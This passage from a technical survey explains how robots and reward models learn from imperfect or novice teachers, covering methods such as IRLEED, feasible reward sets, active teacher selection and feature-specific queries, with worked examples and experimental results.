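Each person's behaviour updates the shared weights and that person's own bias, but not anyone else's bias. The precision rises if the teacher earns more of the reward they seem to be pursuing than the model predicts, and falls if they earn less.

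The likelihood depends on $\theta$ and $\epsilon_i$ only through their sum, so it can't separate the shared reward from the biases. Suppose three teachers act as if a clean run were worth 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the true value is 1. The following explanations predict their behaviour equally well.

| Shared value of a clean run | Biases of the three teachers | Sum of squared biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | −0.9, −0.8, −0.1 | 1.46 |
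| 0.4 | −0.3, −0.2, +0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0 | +0.1, +0.2, +0.9 | 0.86 |

Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward maximises the likelihood, but other rewards do too, and they acknowledge that the learner could set the shared reward to zero and explain everything by individual biases. To prevent this, the general version of their method penalises the squared size of the biases. With the precisions held fixed, this penalty is smallest at a shared value of 0.4, the average of the three. The average would be right if people erred equally in both directions. Here all three have unsteady hands, so the learner treats their common weakness as part of what they want and infers that the most careful of them cares too much about spills.

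In a gridworld test that favoured IRLEED, the researchers drew each of five teachers' biases at random around zero, so the biases tended to cancel. IRLEED's policies earned 30.3 per cent more reward on average than those of maximum entropy IRL. The benefit was greatest when the teachers chose consistently but had large biases.

They also simulated three flawed pilots in *Lunar Lander*, using a separate random network to generate each bias. The next table shows the learned policy's return as a multiple of the best pilot's return. All methods learned only from recorded flights. The standard method, inverse soft-Q learning, did not account for differences in skill.

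| Pilots | ILEED | Standard method | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and biased | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Noisy but unbiased | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Consistent but biased | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Consistent and unbiased | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

ILEED has no term for bias and was no better than the standard method when the pilots were consistently wrong. IRLEED did better than the best pilot in all three flawed groups but made no difference with good pilots.

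Beliaev and Pedarsani also tested IRLEED on recordings of human Atari players, but this test was less relevant to novices because the players were adept. They combined the recordings, which differed from the simulator in colour and frame rate, with runs from a trained policy. IRLEED scored 910 in *Space Invaders* and 9,336 in *Qbert*, compared with 755 and 8,182 for the standard method, and its benefit came from handling the mismatched recordings. The researchers examined the accuracy of the learned reward only in the gridworld, and they give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than ordinary IRL.

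### Teachers whose rewards differ at random

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, by Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, shows that even many teachers can fail to reveal a shared underlying reward when their biases are independent random deviations from it. Each teacher acts perfectly according to weights $w_i = w^* + \eta_i$, where $w^*$ is the underlying reward and $\eta_i$ is a random deviation. The model originally concerned the values of a society, but it applies equally to beginners who misjudge what matters in a task.

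A learner that matches the teachers' average feature counts is guaranteed to earn about as much as the average teacher, given enough teachers. With two features and a discount factor of 0.9, the proof requires about 212,000 teachers for the learner to come within half a unit of that reward with 95 per cent probability. If the teachers' deviations follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and there are $d$ features, the average teacher's shortfall is at most proportional to $d\sigma$. More teachers don't reduce this shortfall, because the average of many imperfect policies is still imperfect.

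The most popular choice may not be the best either. Suppose each of three routes has two merits, both worth 1 in the underlying reward.

| Route | First merit | Second merit | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Teachers who overvalue the first merit take route B, and those who overvalue the second take route C. With a standard deviation of 1 in each weight, 22 per cent of teachers take route A and 39 per cent take each of the others. A learner that treats the most frequent choice as the best therefore picks B or C instead of A, the best route.

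A learner that knows how the deviations are distributed can do better. It looks for the weights that would produce the observed shares, and here those weights are (1, 1). In simulations with 500 teachers, the algorithm of Noothigattu and colleagues found the best option every time even in many cases where it was the least popular. It failed when hardly anyone chose the best option or the deviations were very large. The algorithm handles only a single choice with no later consequences, and it assumes that the deviations follow a bell curve of known width.

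In other cases no algorithm can succeed. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a problem in which two underlying rewards have different best options but lead teachers to choose each option in exactly the same proportions. Even a learner that observed infinitely many teachers and knew the distribution of their deviations could not tell which reward was true. Any algorithm therefore does no better than the average teacher for at least one underlying reward.

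Extra knowledge about the features can overcome this limit. Syed and Schapire proved in 2008 that a learner can outperform its teachers if it knows which features are good and which are bad. Noothigattu and colleagues object that this assumption is unsuitable when teachers disagree about whether a feature is good or bad. It may often be reasonable for a household robot, since a designer can safely assume that spilled coffee is bad without knowing how bad.

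### Limits on how much each teacher loses

A designer may have a rough idea of how good each teacher is, but none of the methods so far uses it. Inverse reinforcement learning can use this idea without a model of how the teacher makes mistakes. The learner keeps only the rewards under which each teacher falls short of optimal by no more than a stated limit. These rewards form the feasible reward set.

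*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one teacher is optimal and that each of the others falls short by no more than a known amount. The optimal teacher shows which action is best, and the others limit how much worse the alternatives can be. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an expert always steers round the laptop. Going round could then be better than going over by anything from 0 to 1. If an amateur always goes over and loses at most 0.3 compared with the expert, going round is better by at most 0.3. If the amateur had gone over in only one run in ten and lost at most 0.05 on average, the limit would be 0.5.

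An amateur who behaves exactly like the expert adds no information about the reward, and neither does one who is allowed to perform so much worse that any reward would fit. Poiani and colleagues conclude that the most informative amateurs act differently from the expert but perform almost as well. Beginners also act differently, but may perform much worse. Poiani and colleagues also find that estimating the feasible set of rewards takes more data with amateurs than with the expert alone.

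Kim and colleagues dispense with the optimal teacher. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that teacher $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, so that the teacher earns $r^\top d_k$. If $\epsilon_k$ is the most that this teacher can lose compared with the best behaviour, a reward is feasible when some function $v$ of the state satisfies

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0^\top v - r^\top d_k \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every teacher } k,$$

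$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

where $\mu_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. The second line makes $v(s)$ at least the best return available from $s$, and the first requires each teacher to come within $\epsilon_k$ of it. The rewards must also be non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale. All these conditions are linear, so a standard linear program can search the set.

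The main advantage over maximum likelihood is that bad teachers can't outvote good ones. Suppose a careful teacher goes round the laptop in 90 per cent of runs and loses at most 0.1. If going over were better by some amount $g$, she would lose $0.9g$, so $g$ can be at most 0.11. Going round could be better by up to 1. If ten beginners then go round in only 30 per cent of runs, and the designer allows each a loss of 0.7, their constraints don't rule out any more rewards.

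If a learner instead pools the eleven teachers' runs, in which the arm goes round 35 per cent of the time, it infers with $\beta = 1$ that going over is better by 0.60. Kim and colleagues prove that maximum entropy learning can go wrong in this way even when the feasible set leaves almost no room for error.

### Choosing one reward from many

The feasible set always contains a reward that is equal for every action, because no teacher loses any return under it. To pick a more useful one, Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the teachers' average return most exceeds that of a baseline policy known to be much worse.

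The choice of baseline can determine which reward the rule picks. In the laptop example, the eleven teachers go round less often than a coin toss would. With a coin toss as the baseline, the rule picks the reward under which going over is better by 0.11, and a robot that optimises it always goes over. With a baseline that always goes over, the rule picks the reward that favours going round as strongly as possible. A uniformly random policy, which Kim and colleagues suggest when no natural baseline exists, is therefore risky with teachers who are often systematically wrong.

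Known differences in how well teachers perform also narrow the choice of reward. If Ann earns at least 0.1 more than Bob, and Bob at least 0.2 more than Carol, then under every remaining reward the best behaviour must earn at least 0.3 more than the worst, which rules out a reward that is equal everywhere. The learner can also penalise rewards that favour actions no teacher took. This makes sense when the teachers together know the whole task, but beginners may all have missed the best action.

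### Twenty teachers who each know one portal

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each of which moves an agent from its entrance to another square. Teachers who didn't know about a portal planned as if it weren't there. In one experiment, every teacher knew a different single portal. In another, the first teacher knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knew all 20. Each teacher gave 100 runs of 40 steps.

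The score is the difference, measured with the learned reward, between the highest possible return and the return of the policy that is best under the true reward, so lower is better. The figures are averages over 20 random maps.

| Teachers | Learner | Score with 1 teacher | Score with 20 teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
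| Each knows one more than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

When each teacher knows only one portal, nineteen out of twenty ignore any given portal, so adding teachers hardly helps a learner that fits the frequencies of their actions. The feasible-set learner improves with more teachers because each one adds a separate constraint. No teacher was close to optimal, and nobody could have ranked them because they were about equally good at different parts of the task.

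However, a reward that is equal everywhere would score a perfect 0, because the best policy loses nothing under it, but a robot couldn't learn anything useful from it. The rule for choosing a reward avoids this extreme case, but a low score still shows only that the best policy does well under the learned reward. Bad policies may also do well under it, as happened in the laptop example with the coin-toss baseline.

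The maximum entropy learner may also have been at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 1 for every teacher and required the rewards to sum to 1, so the learner couldn't correct a wrong $\beta$ by rescaling the reward. Their comparison used only this setting, which may not be the best one for maximum entropy learning.

### A test with a language model

In a second test, Kim and colleagues checked whether the learned score could distinguish a correct answer from a slightly wrong one. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and arithmetic problems that required one to five chained calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Each of five simulated teachers knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training, the model scored the correct answer and a copy of it with one wrong tool name.

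The feasible-set learner preferred the correct answer in 63.7 per cent of cases with one teacher and 75.2 per cent with all five. Maximum entropy learning averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than guessing. This test avoids the weakness of the portal score, because a reward that is equal everywhere cannot pick out the right answer.

But the method had an advantage that it would lack with human beginners. Its baseline answer for each problem was "unknown" at every step, which was exactly the mistake the teachers made, so the comparison with the baseline showed the learner what a mistake looked like. Human mistakes are seldom so easy to recognise. For example, a beginner who adds when she should multiply writes something that is correct in other problems.

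### Where the limits come from

The feasible-set approach replaces the assumption of expertise with an upper bound on how much each teacher loses, and its guarantees depend on that bound being large enough. Suppose the designer in the laptop example thinks the beginners lose at most 0.2, when they actually lose 0.7. Since they go over the laptop in 70 per cent of runs, the approach concludes that going round is better by at most 0.29, which rules out the true difference of 1. A robot that has to weigh the laptop against a shorter path would then take too many risks with the coffee.

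Such an error produces no contradiction that would alert the designer, because a reward that is equal everywhere satisfies every constraint, however tight, and so the feasible set is never empty. Setting the limits too low only pushes the learner towards indifference, while setting them too high leaves it with little information.

Kim and colleagues set the limit at 0.1 for every teacher in both experiments and acknowledge that designers may not know the right values. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while watching how well the learned reward performs on separate test cases, which requires someone who can recognise good performance in those cases. Estimating a limit directly is no easier, because how much a beginner loses by going over the laptop depends on the reward the learner is trying to find.

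## Choosing, training and questioning the teacher

The algorithms described so far take the teacher's behaviour as given and try to tolerate the teacher's errors. A designer can also change what the teacher provides. The learner can choose whom to ask, people can learn to answer in the way the learning algorithm assumes, and a robot can show a teacher which part of the task it has not learned.

### The expertise problem

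A pharmacist can compare two answers about drug interactions but may have little idea which of two computer programs is better. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, argue that the reliability of a comparison depends on both the teacher and the question. They replace the single $\beta$ with a function that gives each teacher $k$ a separate value for every pair of options:

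$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta_k(A,B)\,(r_A - r_B)\big)}.$$

Suppose three pharmacists and one programmer judge answers about medicine and code. Each has a $\beta$ of 3 in their own field and 0.3 outside it, and a correct answer is worth 1 unit more than a wrong one in both fields. If the developer assigns questions at random, the raters pick the correct answer in 86 per cent of medical comparisons and 67 per cent of programming ones. A learner that assumes $\beta = 3$ for every judgement estimates the value of a correct answer over a wrong one at 0.60 units in medicine and 0.23 in programming. This distortion arises because the raters' noise differs between the fields, and sending each question to a specialist in its field removes it.

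Daniels-Koch and Freedman used PEBBLE, an algorithm that learns a reward from comparisons while it trains a policy, to test the benefit of choosing the teacher. Four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different region of behaviour, taught PEBBLE to balance a pole and make a simulated body walk. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation.

| Who answers, and which pairs the learner asks about | Balancing | Walking |
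|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, pairs the learner is unsure about | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most reliable teacher, pairs the learner is unsure about | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most reliable teacher, pairs of similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most reliable teacher, a mixture of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The improvement in walking is clear, but the evidence on balancing is weaker because there were only five runs and they varied so much. The last two rows address pairs that nobody can judge well because each clip falls in a different specialist's region. Asking about similar clips avoids such pairs, but the answers can provide little information, which may be why this approach did worse at balancing.

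The learner in these tests knew how reliable every teacher was on every question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody would know this about real people, and their preliminary attempts to do without this information suggested that the problem is hard.

### Why the most reliable teacher is not always the most informative

A learner that knows which teacher is most reliable may still learn more from a less reliable one. How often a teacher makes mistakes can reveal how much better one option is than another, as in Chan and colleagues' proof about Boltzmann noise.

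The learner asks one teacher one question about carrying the mug round the laptop or over it. In the first column of results, one route is better by 1 unit, but the learner doesn't know which. In the second, it knows that going round is better, but not whether by 1 unit or by 3. The two possibilities are equally likely before the teacher answers, and the figures show how often the learner's best guess is right afterwards.

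| Teacher's $\beta$ | Which route is better? | Better by 1 or by 3? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 3 | 95% | 52% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% |

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, turn this into a rule for choosing a teacher. Before each question, the learner calculates how accurate its belief about the reward would be, on average, after an answer from each teacher, and asks the teacher with the highest average. They tested the rule on simulated restaurant recommendations with three unknown weights and 21 teachers, whose $\beta$ ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, the learner estimated the weights more accurately with this rule than by always asking the most reliable teacher or choosing one at random. The rule favoured reliable teachers at first, while the learner was finding out which features were good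 or bad, and less reliable ones later, when the learner was working out how much each feature mattered.

The advantage depends on the teacher's mistakes following the Boltzmann model with a known $\beta$. Suppose a teacher with $\beta = 1$ values going round at 3 units more, but a confusing screen reverses one in four of her answers. She then picks going round 73 per cent of the time, about as often as a teacher with a clear screen who values it at 1 unit more. A learner that uses the frequency of her mistakes to infer how much she cares will therefore underestimate it. Barnett and colleagues say their analysis leaves out systematic biases, so their result gives no reason to prefer novices whose mistakes have other causes.

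### When to ask, and whom

Questions also take time and money. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) study a machine that must decide at every step whether to act or ask a teacher. If it acts, it earns a reward it can't see. If it asks, it pays the teacher's fee and learns which of two randomly chosen items the teacher prefers. Their algorithm, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), keeps a probability for each possible reward and simulates future sequences of actions and questions to find the most valuable next step.

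In their main example, a program recommends academic conferences to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to her, papers on benchmarks 5 and papers on theory 1. One conference has 80 per cent application papers and 20 per cent theory, and another has 20 per cent application papers and 80 per cent benchmarks. The first is better for her, with an average value of 6.6 per paper against 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the second would be better, by 5.2 to 5.0. The program therefore needs to know how much more she values application papers than benchmark papers.

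The program can ask three professors, whose $\beta$ values are 0, 0.01 and 50. The best one, with $\beta = 50$, prefers application papers whether they are worth 6 or 8. Freedman and colleagues point out that the professor with $\beta = 0.01$ can sometimes be more informative, because that professor's choices depend on the size of the gap in value. In this example the dependence is too weak to be useful in practice. The professor picks application papers 50.7 per cent of the time if they are worth 8 and 50.2 per cent if they are worth 6, so the program would need about 10,000 answers for this difference to equal one standard error.

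Over 1,000 steps on each of 20 such problems, ATS earned more than methods that gathered answers for a fixed period and then stopped asking, and it learned the value of each kind of paper more accurately. However, the fixed-period methods consulted only the professor with $\beta = 0.01$, whose answers are almost random, so much of the gap may come from their choice of professor rather than their schedule. A fairer comparison is with a version of ATS that chose when to ask but was given a random professor, and that version usually failed to identify the best conference.

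ATS requires a value of $\beta$ for each teacher, which Freedman and colleagues suggest estimating by asking every teacher about the same pair of items. If a share $P_k$ of teacher $k$'s answers favour the better item, then $\ln\frac{P_k}{1-P_k}$ is proportional to that teacher's $\beta$. This quantity is about 3 for a teacher who is right 95 per cent of the time and 1 for one who is right 73 per cent of the time, so the first teacher's $\beta$ is about three times the second's. Freedman and colleagues tested this method on simulated teachers with $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 1 and report a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25.

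The calculation requires someone to know which item is better. In the earlier pool of lay and specialist raters, a developer who mistook the fluent wrong answer for the better one would conclude that the lay raters were more reliable. Recruiting specialists by their qualifications, as NVIDIA does for its language-model data, avoids the need to know the better answer in advance.

ATS also assumes that all teachers want the same thing. The rater who accepted a risk of bleeding for pain relief would appear unreliable, and the learner might stop asking people who share that preference. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of reliability could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, leading the system to ask some groups too rarely. They recommend auditing the estimates and adding fairness constraints to how the system chooses teachers.

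### Training people to fit the model

Researchers usually try to make the teacher model more like people, but *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* examines ways to make people's comparisons more like the model. The researchers chose a target model, such as one in which people judge clips by total reward or one in which they judge by regret, and tried three ways of moving people towards it.

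The researchers tried three ways to bring people's choices closer to one of two target models. The first was to show people the information they would need to apply the model. This requires knowing the true reward, so it can't be used to discover one, and the researchers offer it only as a proof of concept. The second was to train people to follow the model before they compared anything. The third was to change the question people answered about each pair. This brought choices closer to either model, but the effect was significant only for particular models in particular settings.

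A comparison can become less useful even as the teacher's answers fit a model better. In the earlier example, one clip shows a robot taking two steps towards its goal and the other shows it taking two steps away. A teacher who judges by regret with $\beta = 1$ prefers the first clip 98 per cent of the time. If she learned to add up only the reward within each clip, she would choose at random, because both clips total −2. Her answers would then fit the summed-reward model perfectly, but the robot could no longer learn from this pair that moving towards the goal is better.

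A more serious objection is that training may change which preferences people express, as well as how they calculate them. Suppose a developer teaches raters to ignore tone when they compare two replies from a language model, because tone can disguise errors. A rater who values a kind reply to a distressed person may stop choosing it. The labels become more consistent and fit the reward model better, but the reward now omits something the rater wanted. Researchers who assign the goal can check whether trained people still pursue it. But when people judge by their own values, better agreement with the model doesn't show whether the training removed a mistake or suppressed a preference.

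This doesn't rule out all training. People can gain a missing skill by practicing with a robot's controls, or learn facts that a log leaves out, without being told how to weigh one aim against another. Teaching them a particular rule for choosing is riskier.

### Teachers who demonstrate in order to teach

Training can also create a mismatch between how the teacher teaches and how the learner assumes they teach. The standard models describe a literal teacher, who does the task as well as possible and ignores being watched. A pedagogic teacher chooses a demonstration for what it will reveal to the learner. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2020), Milli and Dragan analyse what happens when the learner assumes the wrong kind of teacher.

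Suppose two routes are equally long, but one passes beside the laptop and the other goes over it. A literal teacher who wants to protect the laptop always takes the first route, while one who doesn't care takes each route half the time. A pedagogic teacher who doesn't care always goes over the laptop, since only that route shows the robot that going over it is allowed.

| Learner's assumption | Odds that the teacher wants to protect the laptop, after seeing her go beside it |
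|---|---|
| She is literal | 2 to 1 |
| She is pedagogic | certain |

(The table assumes that both kinds of preference are equally likely and that the teacher makes no slips.)

When a pedagogic teacher goes beside the laptop, a learner that treats her as literal reaches the right conclusion with too little confidence. If a literal teacher who doesn't care about the laptop happens to take the same route, a learner that treats her as pedagogic becomes certain that she does care, because it assumes she avoided going over the laptop to tell it something.

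A learner that mistakes a pedagogic teacher for a literal one should do at least as well as a learner that makes the opposite mistake. If the teacher is literal, assuming so is by definition the best the learner can do, so assuming that she is pedagogic cannot improve its inferences. If the teacher is pedagogic and knows that the learner will take her literally, she can choose a demonstration that works at least as well as a literal teacher's.

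This argument fails if the teacher does not know how the robot learns, and a novice may not. To show that the laptop matters, she might swing the mug a metre away from it when 30 centimetres would be enough. If the robot treats this detour as the path she prefers, it will infer that the extra distance is worth the longer path and keep making needlessly wide detours.

### Asking for a demonstration of what is missing

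A robot can avoid some of this guesswork by telling the teacher what it needs to see. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues consider a person who keeps a coffee mug upright but pays little attention to how close it passes to a laptop. They give each feature its own rationality parameter:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big).$$

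The behaviour depends only on the product $\beta_i\theta_i$. If the product is near zero for distance from the laptop, the person may be indifferent to the laptop ($\theta_i \approx 0$) or may have neglected it while concentrating on something else ($\beta_i \approx 0$). More demonstrations of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, so the robot asks the person.

To decide what to ask about, the robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. A person controlling the mug's height keeps it nearly constant, but a distance the person is ignoring might be 10 centimetres in one demonstration and 70 in the next. Since some features naturally vary more than others, the researchers first simulate people who attend to different sets of features and record how much variation each set produces. The robot then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the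 variation it has seen. A language model removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant, such as the distance from an apple.

The robot next names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When it combines the two sets, it assumes a high $\beta$ for that feature in the new demonstrations and a low one in the old, and the reverse for the other features. It can treat the new demonstrations as pedagogic in this way because it told the person which feature to show.

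In simulations with four relevant features, a robot arm received ten demonstrations that completely ignored one or two of the features, then up to five targeted demonstrations. When the first ten ignored one feature, the method recovered the reward better than asking about features at random did. When they ignored two, the method was still better, but the size of its advantage depended on which two.

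The variation test works much less well for mistakes that recur. A novice who carries the mug over the laptop in every run produces almost no variation in that feature. The robot would infer that she had demonstrated it carefully and would not ask about it.

### What happened with human teachers

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people, who had moderate experience with robots on average, to guide a real robot arm by hand. Everyone gave demonstrations under three conditions: the robot asked for a demonstration without comment, first showed the path it would take, or named the feature it was uncertain about. In each condition, each person gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features. The researchers added these to a fixed set of initial demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved, as a fraction of the range of true rewards among the test paths.

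| Request | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No comment | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its path | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

The difference between naming the feature and the other two requests was statistically significant, but the improvement was only about 2 per cent of the range. Much of that improvement also came from how the learner weighted the demonstrations. Only the figure of +0.021 uses a separate $\beta$ for each feature. With one $\beta$ for all features, the demonstrations that people gave after hearing the feature's name changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the others. With separate values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature may therefore help mainly by affecting how the learner interprets the demonstrations that follow.

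People asked to demonstrate a named feature mostly reported emphasising it, whereas people who had watched the robot's path often misidentified the problem. The first group also controlled the other features less tightly, as the weighting assumes. But the request did not make clear what the robot needed to learn about the named feature. Some people took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer to it than before, while others moved as far away as they could.

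Naming the feature did not significantly reduce participants' workload, and they didn't prefer it. Five chose it as their favourite, five chose seeing the robot's path, and two chose the request without comment. The robot also always named the right feature, and the researchers had told participants all four aims in advance, neither of which a household robot could rely on.

### Asking for comparisons instead

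Someone who neglected a feature because it was hard to control may do no better when asked to demonstrate it again. In Merker and colleagues' *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot uses the same diagnosis to choose pairs of paths for the person to compare.

The usual way to combine the two kinds of feedback is to learn a belief from the demonstrations and refine it with comparisons. After a careless demonstration, the early comparisons have to correct a wrong belief. For example, suppose the demonstrations leave odds of 20 to 1 that the person doesn't care about the laptop, when she does. If she picks the path further from it 95 per cent of the time and an indifferent person would do so half the time, each choice of that path multiplies the odds that she cares by 1.9. The learner needs five such choices before the odds favour her caring. Starting from even odds, it would need only one.

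The method therefore has the robot revise its belief before asking anything. The robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about features the person attended to, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of paths whose comparison should reduce its remaining uncertainty most, and these paths tend to differ in the neglected feature. It can also tell the person to concentrate on that feature.

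In two simulated scenes, one with a hot stove and one with a coffee cup, editing the belief raised the reward by an average of 13.0 per cent over the usual method after five comparisons, and by 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four comparisons with two neglected features. If the diagnosis is wrong, the robot may discard good information about a feature that the person had demonstrated well.

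Directing a person's attention to one feature can make it harder to learn how she weighs that feature against others. If she ignores everything else, her answers show whether she wants the mug further from the laptop, but not how much longer a path she would accept to keep it there. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance rose over the first few comparisons, then fell as the learner gave that feature more weight at the expense of the others. Merker and colleagues suggest gradually widening the person's attention but haven't tested when to do so.

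In a further study, another 12 people compared simulated paths under four conditions, with and without the edited belief and with and without an explanation of what to focus on. Each person answered ten questions for each of two neglected features in every condition. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, by similar amounts when used alone, and the combination worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But people did not clearly prefer having explanations, and one person wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest.

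Comparisons were much less physically demanding than the hand-guided demonstrations in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7 out of 100). Overall workload was also lower, at 17.4 against 24.2, but this difference was not significant. The comparison study again favoured the robot, because a simulated teacher supplied the careless demonstrations, the learner was given the exact features that teacher had neglected, and participants knew the four aims. The results show that people can apply a stated aim to a pair of clips, but a novice who has never thought about the laptop might not be able to do so.

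Both methods also rely on a language model to estimate what a typical person cares about. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said a learner needs, and it can exclude an unusual but sincere concern. If the model labels the apple irrelevant, the robot will never ask about it, even if this person wants the mug kept away from it. Asking about a feature creates the opposite risk, since a person who doesn't care about the laptop may assume from the question that she should. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues propose that a robot first ask whether an uncertain feature matters to the person, and only then request a demonstration of how to handle it.
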